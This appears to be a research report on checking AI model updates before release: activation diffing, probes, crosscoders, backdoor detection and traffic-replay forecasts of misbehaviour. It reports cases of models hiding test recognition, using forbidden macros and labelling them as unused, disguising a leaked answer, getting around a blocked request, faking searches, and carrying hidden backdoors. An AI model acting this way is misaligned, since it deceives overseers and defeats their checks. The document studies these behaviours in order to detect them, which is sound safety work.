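A large change in outputs can be harmless, because developers train new checkpoints to behave differently. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) suggests declaring before training which kinds of requests the update should affect, then testing for changes in all the others. For example, a developer who trains a model to give better tax advice would expect its tax answers to change, but would need to explain a shift in how it talks about self-harm.

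Richter and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 on ordinary tasks and compared their toxicity with that of a version trained to refuse less. The most toxic version was one trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. A developer that tested only those skills would have missed this side effect.

Small harmful changes can also accumulate. If each of ten successive releases raises a misbehaviour rate by 10%, and the developer accepts every increase as minor, the final rate will be 2.6 times the original. Comparing each candidate with an older fixed checkpoint, as well as with the current baseline, would reveal the trend.

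A difference can also matter before it is statistically clear. Suppose the candidate deletes three customers' databases in simulation and the baseline deletes none. If both models deleted databases at the same rate, all three cases would come from one model a quarter of the time, so this result would not show that the candidate is worse. The developer would still need to investigate the three trajectories before giving either model permission to delete a database.

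## What can a comparison of internal activations add?

Besides comparing outputs, a developer with access to the weights can compare the internal activations of the candidate and the baseline. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers what changed between two versions of a program. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, argue that its main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to know in advance what to look for. But an internal change can be hard to interpret and may not affect behaviour.

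### The basic comparison

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and each layer reads these numbers and adds to their values. These are the activations that most of the methods below use. Researchers often record them near the middle of the network, where they expect the richest information.

The developer feeds the same text to both models. Processing a fixed text involves no random choice of tokens, so any difference in the activations beyond tiny numerical fluctuations comes from the weights.

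Traffic replay gives both models the same prefix, so the developer can compare their activations on that text. Once the models start responding, their texts diverge, and a difference in activations may only reflect different wording. To compare activations on a response, the developer can run both models on the same finished response.

Let h_C(x) and h_B(x) be the candidate's and baseline's activations on text x, at a chosen layer and token. The mean difference is:

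d = average over all texts of [h_C(x) − h_B(x)]

This is a list of numbers, one for each activation. Some activations always vary widely, so a fair measure of the overall change divides each difference by its normal variation:

D = √[(1/n) × Σ (dᵢ ÷ σᵢ)²]

Here n is the number of activations, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of activation i across texts in the baseline.

A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, the average change in the probe's score is:

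Δs = w · d = Σ wᵢdᵢ

In an invented example, each model has only four activations:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline average | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Candidate average | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Difference (d) | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Normal variation (σ) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Difference ÷ variation | 0.6 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

The scaled distance is √[(0.36 + 0.64) ÷ 4] = 0.5, or half a standard deviation. A deception probe with weights (1, 2, −2, 0) rises by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. A probe for test recognition with weights (2, 1, 3, 0) changes by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, even though the model has changed, because a probe detects movement only along its own direction. The distance measures movement in every direction but doesn't show what the movement means.

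Like an overall refusal rate, the mean can hide changes that cancel out, so the developer should examine individual texts and topics too.

Deciding how large a distance should cause concern is harder. A second run of the baseline serves as the control for outputs, but on fixed text it gives almost identical activations, so every retrained candidate would look highly unusual beside it. Harmless retraining is a better comparison. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares a model trained on harmful examples with one trained on benign examples from the same subject, so that shifts due to the subject cancel out. A developer could also compare the candidate's shift with the shifts between earlier releases that caused no trouble.

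### When subtraction is valid

Subtracting activations makes sense only if corresponding activations represent roughly the same thing in both models. This is approximately true of two checkpoints from the same lineage, because further training starts from the existing weights and usually changes them only slightly.

The candidate's activations can still fail to match the baseline's. In one set of experiments with Google's small Gemma 3 model, fine-tuning seemed to have changed the activations so much that replacing them with the original values along any direction disrupted the model. The developer can check for this by applying the baseline's probe to the candidate's activations on labelled examples. If the probe no longer separates the examples, a change in its score on real traffic means little.

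A newly pretrained model starts from different random weights, so its seventh activation has no particular relationship to the seventh activation in the old model. It may also have more activations per token and split text into tokens differently. The developer therefore has to train a new probe on the new model's activations, using the same labelled examples. The developer can compare how many labelled cases each probe detects at the same false-alarm rate, but not their raw scores, which are on different scales. To look for unknown differences, the developer needs a dictionary of concepts that covers both models.

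Simple subtraction is therefore better suited to an update of an existing model than to a new generation.

### What the mean difference can reveal

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested how much information the mean difference in activations contains. They studied 33 models finetuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens.

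They then translated the differences into related words. For the baking model, these included "culinary", although the web text was unrelated to baking. They also added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote, which exaggerated the effect of its training. Changing activations to see how behaviour responds is called steering.

An AI agent that used these activation results and asked the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of them. The best agent without the activation results could ask 50 questions but succeeded for only 39%. The activations therefore contained information that was difficult to get by chatting with the models.

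However, a candidate for general release rarely comes from such narrow training. The broad training that produces chatbots left little or no detectable trace. Adding one unrelated example for every ten narrow ones weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. The researchers suspect that the traces were a form of overfitting. The method is therefore more promising for a small, specialised update than for a candidate that combines many kinds of training.

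*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tries to describe activation differences in ordinary sentences rather than single words. It tests whether a translator trained on individual activations from one model can also interpret a difference between two models.

### Probes and persona vectors

To build a probe, a developer needs examples with and without the property it should detect. For test recognition, Anthropic generated prompts that described a situation as a test and prompts that described the same situation without that framing. It used the difference between the average activations for the two sets as the probe's direction.

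Persona vectors apply the same idea to character traits. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an automated process can build one from nothing more than a description of the trait. It collects activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, then subtracts the averages:

v = average with the trait − average without it

The candidate's shift along the vector is (v · d) ÷ ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the vector's length. A positive result means the candidate's activations have moved towards the trait.

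Anthropic's researchers published the method in 2025, and the company used it on Claude Mythos Preview. The company fed the same partial transcripts to two checkpoints, the final model and the base model from before it was trained to be an assistant. Vectors linked to rigour were stronger in the final model, while emotion vectors were mostly similar. The comparison was part of a study of destructive actions, not a test for release.

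Steering provided evidence that these vectors affected behaviour. When Anthropic strengthened the "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" vectors, an earlier version of the model deliberated more and took fewer destructive actions.

The emotion vectors had less intuitive effects. Strengthening the "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made destructive actions more common, while strengthening those for frustration and paranoia made them less common. A reviewer who judged a candidate by the names of these vectors might have mistaken a rise in calmness for an improvement.

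Probes can also fail on new kinds of input because they learn accidental features of their training examples. If every positive example contains the word "test", a probe for test recognition may respond to a homework question that contains the word and miss a staged scenario that never mentions testing. Anthropic found its own probe for test recognition somewhat noisy, and the probe's results only weakly matched those of another internal method.

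Before relying on a probe, the developer should check it on labelled examples from recent traffic, including languages and tools that were absent from its training examples. Even a reliable probe detects only the property it was built to detect.

### Sparse features before and after training

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to search for a much wider range of changes. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

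*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used this method at OpenAI to study a surprising side effect of training. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one subject, it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, when someone needed money quickly, a version trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

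Wang and colleagues compared the average strength of 2.1 million features before and after the training, using 44 test prompts. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misaligned behaviour. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Among the models they examined, the increase in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the aligned ones.

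The feature could also give an early warning. When 5% of the training examples were bad, it was already substantially more active, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned behaviour appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the misalignment test too, but it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests.

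These results are strong evidence that activations can show a problem that a particular behavioural test misses. But the test used only 44 prompts, and a large replay might have revealed the problem through rare bad answers.

Wang and colleagues also had several advantages. They knew which misbehaviour to look for, had prompts that produced it, and compared models before and after a short period of training. To see how much depended on the test prompts, they repeated the first step using only the training data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activation increased most. A developer could have found them by reading 100 descriptions, but without a known misbehaviour it would have been harder to show which features mattered.

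### Crosscoders and their artefacts

A crosscoder extends the idea by learning one dictionary for two models. Each feature j has a single strength, f_j(x), for a given text, but a separate direction in each model. Leaving out constant terms:

h_B(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x) × b_j

h_C(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x) × c_j

If a feature's direction has almost no length in the baseline, the feature appears to be new in the candidate. A common score compares the two lengths:

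Δ_j = ½ × [1 + (‖c_j‖ − ‖b_j‖) ÷ max(‖c_j‖, ‖b_j‖)]

A score of 1 suggests that only the candidate has the feature, 0 that only the baseline has it, and 0.5 that it is equally important in both. If the direction is twice as long in the candidate as in the baseline, the score is 0.75.

This score can be misleading. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways the original training method makes a shared concept look new. That method penalises long directions to keep the dictionary sparse. If a concept is weaker in the baseline, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero even though the concept is still present.

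The other artefact arises when the dictionary represents the same concept differently in the two models. For example, it might use one feature for "polite refusal" in the candidate, but a combination of two features, "politeness" and "refusal", in the baseline. The "polite refusal" feature would then appear to be unique to the candidate.

When Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most features the original method identified as unique to the chat version had at least one of these problems. A different method, BatchTopK, largely removed both problems. It keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text instead of penalising length.

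Even the improved dictionary was incomplete. Minder and colleagues adjusted the base model's activations using everything the crosscoder had learned, then ran them through the later layers of the chat model. This closed 78% of the gap in predictions near the start of responses, but only 59% over full responses. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in different situations. This seriously limits its use for testing candidates, because a model could become less safe by applying its existing refusal feature to the wrong requests.

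Crosscoders can also compare models from different lineages. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model and trained the dictionary on 100 million pairs of activations from a Llama and a Qwen model. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Steering the Qwen feature changed how much the model censored answers on sensitive topics.

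They also tested whether the shared part of the dictionary matched concepts between the models. They translated a persona vector for sycophancy from Llama into Qwen's coordinates, and it made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way.

In an artificial test with known answers, Jiralerspong and Bricken's method found more of the real differences than standard crosscoders did, but it generally reported more false ones too. They consider this a good trade for safety audits. That is reasonable if the developer has time to check the extra leads. They also suggest, as a hypothetical example, that model diffing could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release.

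### What Anthropic found inside Claude Mythos Preview

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined sparse features with an activation verbaliser, a model that turns activations into short plain-language descriptions. Anthropic did much of this work on early versions of the model, so the findings may not fully describe the final one.

To check whether the model recognised tests without saying so, Anthropic first removed scenarios that mentioned testing. It then ran the verbaliser just before each response and had a grader check the descriptions for signs that the model saw the scenario as an evaluation. The grader found such signs in the 29% of transcripts mentioned earlier.

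The rate was much lower for individual turns than for whole transcripts, because one sign was enough to count a transcript. Signs that the model recognized a test appeared in 7.6% of turns, usually without any mention in its text, and another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

Anthropic also examined 465 transcripts of employees using the model for coding. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested test recognition in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, and the model's output never mentioned it. This low rate makes it less likely that the method finds test recognition everywhere. However, Anthropic notes that the verbaliser can invent details, and that false signs might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

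When Anthropic used steering to weaken the activations related to test recognition in an early version of the model, misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse. It still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering. The tests therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

Anthropic also found internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment during unwanted actions. In one training task, the model was not supposed to use macros, which are small programs inside documents. It used them anyway and added a label to say it hadn't. The verbaliser described the label as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", but the model's own text contained no such reasoning.

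In another case, a database search returned an answer the model was not supposed to see. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests the leak was an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the answer with an artificially wide margin of error to avoid suspicion.

The model's written reasoning already showed this last step, so discovering it did not require the activations. They were more useful for distinguishing the accident from the concealment that followed, two problems that a developer would fix differently.

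Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of this kind of cover-up in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and none from the final version.

Later models showed similar patterns. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5's activations indicated that it was aware some of its reckless actions were transgressive, and that the model did not always mention it when it recognised a test. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the distinction had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

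### Do activations reveal what outputs hide?

In the Mythos Preview cases, the model's actions were visible in the transcripts. The activations added evidence about why the model took them, and a way to choose which transcripts to read. Anthropic sampled transcripts during training and flagged those in which a worrying feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and reviewed the most concerning groups by hand. In one transcript found this way, the model searched its files for the criteria a grader would use.

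The strong results from narrow training also need a fairer comparison than the one with an agent that chats with the model. A developer can also see the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, which are outputs that users never see. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares these scores between two models on ordinary text and lists the tokens that training made more likely.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested the two approaches on the same models. These were versions of Qwen3.5-4B trained to have backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Each approach produced ranked lists of words, and the paper measured how high a word describing the hidden behaviour ranked in those lists.

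On the standard backdoors, comparing output scores worked as well as any other method, so comparing activations doesn't always provide more useful information than carefully comparing outputs.

Petrowitsch and colleagues then trained backdoored models to behave like the original on prompts without the trigger. Comparing outputs and comparing activations both became much less effective at finding the backdoor, while their best method for comparing weights was mostly unaffected. Other changes to the training hid backdoors from the weight comparison, but not from the output or activation comparisons.

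If a fault does not show up on ordinary text, comparing activations on replayed ordinary conversations is likely to miss it too.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* reports a similar result, but its experiment did not compare the activations of the two models under test. Its internal features came from a separate model that read both models' responses, so the result is less relevant here.

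Comparing activations may also fail to explain an obvious change in behaviour. Anthropic took transcripts in which Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut them off just before the unwanted action, and had both the base model and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions more often than the base model. Anthropic struggled to trace these increases to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. A simple text search of the training data was sometimes more informative, because it found examples that had directly reinforced the behaviour.

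### Harmless shifts and misleading labels

A feature can change for a harmless reason, such as new training data about the same subject. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger highly in the backdoored model, but just as highly in the control model, so the ranking showed only that the model had learned to recognise the phrase, not that the phrase caused bad behaviour.

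*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also identifies this as a challenge for model diffing. One remedy is to start with a dictionary trained on the base model and introduce the new data and the new weights in separate stages. This requires two checkpoints of one model and the data used to train them, according to an account in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication for interpretability research. A developer testing its own update should already have both.

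Labels can also suggest too much. A feature that Anthropic called "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active when Mythos Preview emptied some files instead of deleting them. A bug had left the model without the tool for deleting files, and emptying them completed the task. The label describes the texts that usually activate the feature, so it doesn't show that the model felt guilt.

Different tools may also support different interpretations. When Mythos Preview tried to get around a blocked request, features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbaliser's output suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of circumventing a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

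Even the direction of a change in a feature's activation can be ambiguous. Strongly increasing a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model refuse to continue an improper search for credentials. Decreasing it also reduced the searching, because the model did the task by ordinary means. If this feature were more active in a candidate than in the baseline, testers would have to examine the candidate's behaviour to tell whether it was more reckless or more alert to danger.

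Researchers can reduce the risk of choosing a convenient explanation after seeing the results by deciding in advance what to test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of internal directions before training any misaligned models, then tests those directions against random ones. A developer testing a release could similarly choose features and make predictions before examining the candidate checkpoint.

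Choosing a short list would also limit the false alarms that come from testing many features at once.

### Is this part of any release decision?

No developer appears to have published a release gate that compares a candidate's activations with a baseline's on replayed traffic. Such a gate would combine practices that developers have described separately.

The closest published example is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which uses "internals based diffing" to study how the model changed during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that representations of "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger over that period. *Tim Hua's Shortform* similarly reports that features related to evaluations became active more often. Anthropic did this work as part of its assessment before release, but it compared stages of one model's training, not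 a candidate with the model already in service.

Interpretability researchers took part in Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. Besides replaying coding prompts, the team tested a version of the model with its test recognition suppressed. But the published list of checks doesn't mention comparing the model's activations with those of the previous model. OpenAI's published replay method relies on graders that read text, and the company has described its activation probes as part of monitoring.

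A developer could combine these methods by recording both models' activations on the replayed prefixes and ranking the largest changes in probes and features. It could then replay more conversations of the kinds where those changes were greatest and grade the responses. Nobody has published how often these changes precede misbehaviour after release, so there is no tested threshold for blocking a candidate on activations alone.

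## How well does replay predict behaviour after release?

OpenAI has checked replay forecasts against real traffic, mainly in the study by Williams and colleagues. The forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right, and for GPT-5.4 they were within a factor of two of the real rate in 15 of 20 categories. But overall they were no more accurate than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, and one forecast was wrong by a factor of 21.

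### When OpenAI fixed its forecasts

A forecast is a fair test only if the forecasters can't adjust it to fit the outcome. Even careful researchers who already know the results may choose filters or settings that happen to reproduce them. This is a concern for the study's three earlier releases, which Williams and colleagues analysed retrospectively, using GPT-5 as the starting point and making forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

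GPT-5.4 provided a stricter test. Williams and colleagues preregistered their predictions, scoring rule and statistical tests on 6 March 2026. They describe this as before the release, although OpenAI's system card is dated 5 March. After the release, they made the replay environment more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April, keeping the same categories, scoring and tests. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until 21 April.

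The main analysis uses the April predictions. The team could not have tuned them to the outcomes, but a developer deciding in early March whether to release the model would not have had them. The March predictions better show what OpenAI could have learned from replay at the time, and they performed less well.

The study compares replay with two simpler methods. One is a no-change forecast, which repeats the previous model's measured rate in each category. The other uses challenging prompts, real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these prompts in its launch decisions, but they cover only nine of the categories, all concerning harmful content.

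### Would a problem grow or shrink?

Across the three forecast releases, the real rate of a harmful-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. When Williams and colleagues included other kinds of misbehaviour, replay was right for 84% of the large changes. Its lead was smaller when they also counted small changes in harmful content, with replay right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts right in 16.

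The gap between replay's 12 correct predictions and the challenging prompts' 7 depends partly on ties. In three of the 13 cases, all concerning extremist content, neither the old model nor the new one failed on any challenging prompt, so the prompts gave no direction and the study counted them as wrong. Without those cases, replay leads by 9 of 10 to 7 of 10. It is reasonable to penalise a test that cannot detect a rare problem, but the two methods pointed in opposite directions only twice, and replay was right both times.

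Only four of the 13 cases come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts. Replay predicted all four correctly, and the challenging prompts predicted two. Replay's one error among the 13 was for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where both methods predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns.

These figures start from changes that really happened, which a developer cannot know in advance, so the forecasts are a more useful starting point for judging how far to trust a warning. By the published rates, replay forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and the real rate moved that far in the same direction in seven of those 12. In one of the other five, replay forecast that GPT-5.2 would help with violent wrongdoing less than half as often as GPT-5.1, but the real rate rose by about a quarter.

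### How close were the rates?

Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecasts, 20 for each of the three models, with the real rates. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because misbehaviour that is common in one model tends to be common in the next. Any method that ranks fabricated facts far above extremist content will therefore produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and about 0.87 for the no-change forecast. Both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

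Individual categories differed much more. All the rates below are per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, replay forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
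| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay was most accurate for lying about tools. GPT-5.4 did this about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the forecast was within 5% of the real rate. In the last three rows, the forecast was for the rate to fall from GPT-5.2's level, but it rose.

### Why "no change" was hard to beat

For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real result. If p is the forecast rate and the grader flags K of N real responses, the score is:

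loss = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

For calculator hacking, the replay forecast was less accurate than the no-change forecast, which assumes GPT-5.2's old rate. The replay forecast had a loss of about 0.0039, compared with about 0.0033 for the no-change forecast (lower is better).

Replay's average loss over all 20 categories was slightly higher than that of the no-change forecast. If neither method were better, each category's difference would be equally likely to favour either one, so the team recalculated the average with the differences reversed in every possible combination. Replay did at least as well as it really had in 66% of the combinations (p = 0.66). The study therefore provides no evidence that replay's rates were more accurate overall, although it does not show that they were worse.

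This is compatible with replay's success at predicting whether rates would rise or fall. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so copying the old rate was nearly right, while replay introduced errors of its own. Replay was closer than the old rate to the real rate in only three of the nine categories that changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but in eight of the 11 that changed more.

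The second figure favours replay because it covers only categories that changed, where the no-change forecast had to be wrong. But developers most need to know about those categories, and a no-change forecast can never predict a change.

The scoring rule also gives common misbehaviours more weight. The fabricated-facts forecast was wrong by a factor of only 2.5, but it raised replay's average loss more than the calculator-hacking forecast did. With the fabricated-facts category excluded, replay would have had the lower average loss.

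The results also changed between the first filing and the final analysis. The table lists the number of categories in which replay had the lower loss, and the p-value for the average difference.

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Blinded update, 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
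| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The March forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative. The April update improved the overall results but not every forecast. For example, it lowered the harassment forecast from the 47 per 100,000 turns in OpenAI's system card to 36.5, further from the real rate of 63.4.

After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. A calculation error had weakened the challenging-prompt forecasts. A copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. Correcting the mistakes reduced replay's advantage, but because the team changed the inputs after seeing the results, the test can no longer confirm the hypothesis they registered beforehand. They therefore say that replay's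 final win over challenging prompts is not confirmatory, even though p = 0.047 is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The challenging prompts were also a weak baseline for forecasting rates. To convert failure rates on these prompts into rates in ordinary use, the team had to fit a line for each category through data from only three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, this method predicted 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. The published scores imply that the no-change forecast would have beaten the challenging prompts by almost as much as replay did.

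### The calculator-hacking miss

Traffic replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would do arithmetic in the browser and pass it off as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns. In real traffic, the grader found 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the predicted rate.

A developer who relied on this forecast would have concluded that the problem had fallen by about 85% from GPT-5.2's real rate of 11.0, when it had actually tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form. OpenAI adds that even occasional large errors cast doubt on the other forecasts, because a developer cannot easily tell whether a predicted surge is real.

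The team attributes the miss mainly to differences between the replay environment and the live product. This is plausible because the behaviour depends on a browser tool, which the replay has to offer and whose results it has to return much as ChatGPT would.

### Environment or prefixes?

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the live product, or because users' conversations have changed since the developer collected the prefixes. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic after release. In the notation introduced earlier:

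r(5.4) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.2)]

The left side is the full error, the real rate divided by the forecast. The first bracket is the environment error, since only the environment differs. The second is the prefix error, since only the source of the conversations differs.

The two errors can cancel. If the environment halves the measured rate of a misbehaviour and the old prefixes double it, the forecast will be right by luck. A small total error is therefore weak evidence that the replay was realistic.

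The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no category's estimate would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The estimate for calculator hacking was off by a factor of about 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight (21 ÷ 2.5).

This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. Williams and colleagues say they have since fixed the serving-software mismatch they suspect was the main cause. Public evidence that the fix worked is limited. In its April system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI still reported sometimes significant biases when it compared replayed GPT-5.4 responses with real ones. Later pipeline changes ruled out a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts, so GPT-5.4 appears to be the only release with a published, blinded check.

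A developer that has replayed the baseline on its own traffic could adjust the forecast for the candidate by the baseline's environment error, but only if the environment distorts both models equally.

### Could the model tell it was in a replay?

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use. They also used monitors to search its written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people might grade or oversee it.

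| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Replay was far closer to real use than to the traditional tests. When the model misclassified a real conversation as a test, the user was often informally trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

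All three rates were slightly lower in replay than in real use. A reply to the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests that models become suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this explains the difference when the replay does not simulate tools. If so, the rates were lower partly because the replay unrealistically left out some of these events.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations, but a candidate has to continue conversations written by another model and might notice the unfamiliar style. The two measures based on reasoning also miss any awareness of being tested that the model does not write down. Anthropic found such awareness in 29% of its test transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview.

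Replay may predict behaviour less closely for newer models and agents. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools, and the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of trajectories for GPT-6 Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so the replay itself may not explain the whole gap. The comparison between the two candidates changed little when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness. Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol across all tasks and about 57% fewer on the remaining tasks.

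### What outside auditors can learn from public chats

Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were less accurate. Williams and colleagues found that they were off by a mean factor of 2.44 across three models, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. If an auditor measures a rate of 20 per 100,000 on WildChat, the real rate could plausibly be as low as 8 or as high as 49, and some errors will be larger. Sheahan and Carroll tested five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

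WildChat can also help to compare models, though not reliably. When used to predict which of two OpenAI models would do better, it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat prompts also revealed calculator hacking, a fault specific to GPT-5.1, about as often as it occurred in real use, even though the prompts were written long before that model existed.

When Williams and colleagues hid the models' reasoning from the grader, to match what outside auditors can see, the mean error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115). But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled in one category, concealed uncertainty. This makes sense because a confident answer may show no sign of the model's uncertainty.

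Sheahan and Carroll considered six categories most connected with agents' work, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. Raw errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. An auditor would need a different public dataset to assess a coding agent.

Sheahan and Carroll compared their WildChat ranking of models from different companies with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to look for serious misbehaviour such as deception and undermining oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order. The researchers had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates.

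Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also affects serious misbehaviour. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts or complying too readily, in which case the agreement provides little evidence about rare and dangerous failures. They don't know which is correct.

An auditor can therefore use WildChat to decide which problems deserve a closer look, or to spot a model that is much worse than others at ordinary conversation. It is too imprecise to show that a model meets a fixed limit, such as fewer than 10 breaches per 100,000 turns. Williams and colleagues note that WildChat came from ChatGPT users, so it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of others. No one has compared WildChat forecasts with real traffic from another company's models.

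### What could make a good forecast misleading?

The study measures accuracy by comparing a grader's labels before release with the same grader's labels afterwards. If the grader misses a kind of deception both times, the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates of deception are too low.

This matters most for categories where the grader must read the model's reasoning to tell a lie from a mistake. Williams and colleagues reply that models' reasoning still generally reveals their intentions, but they warn that future models may write down less of their reasoning or learn to hide it.

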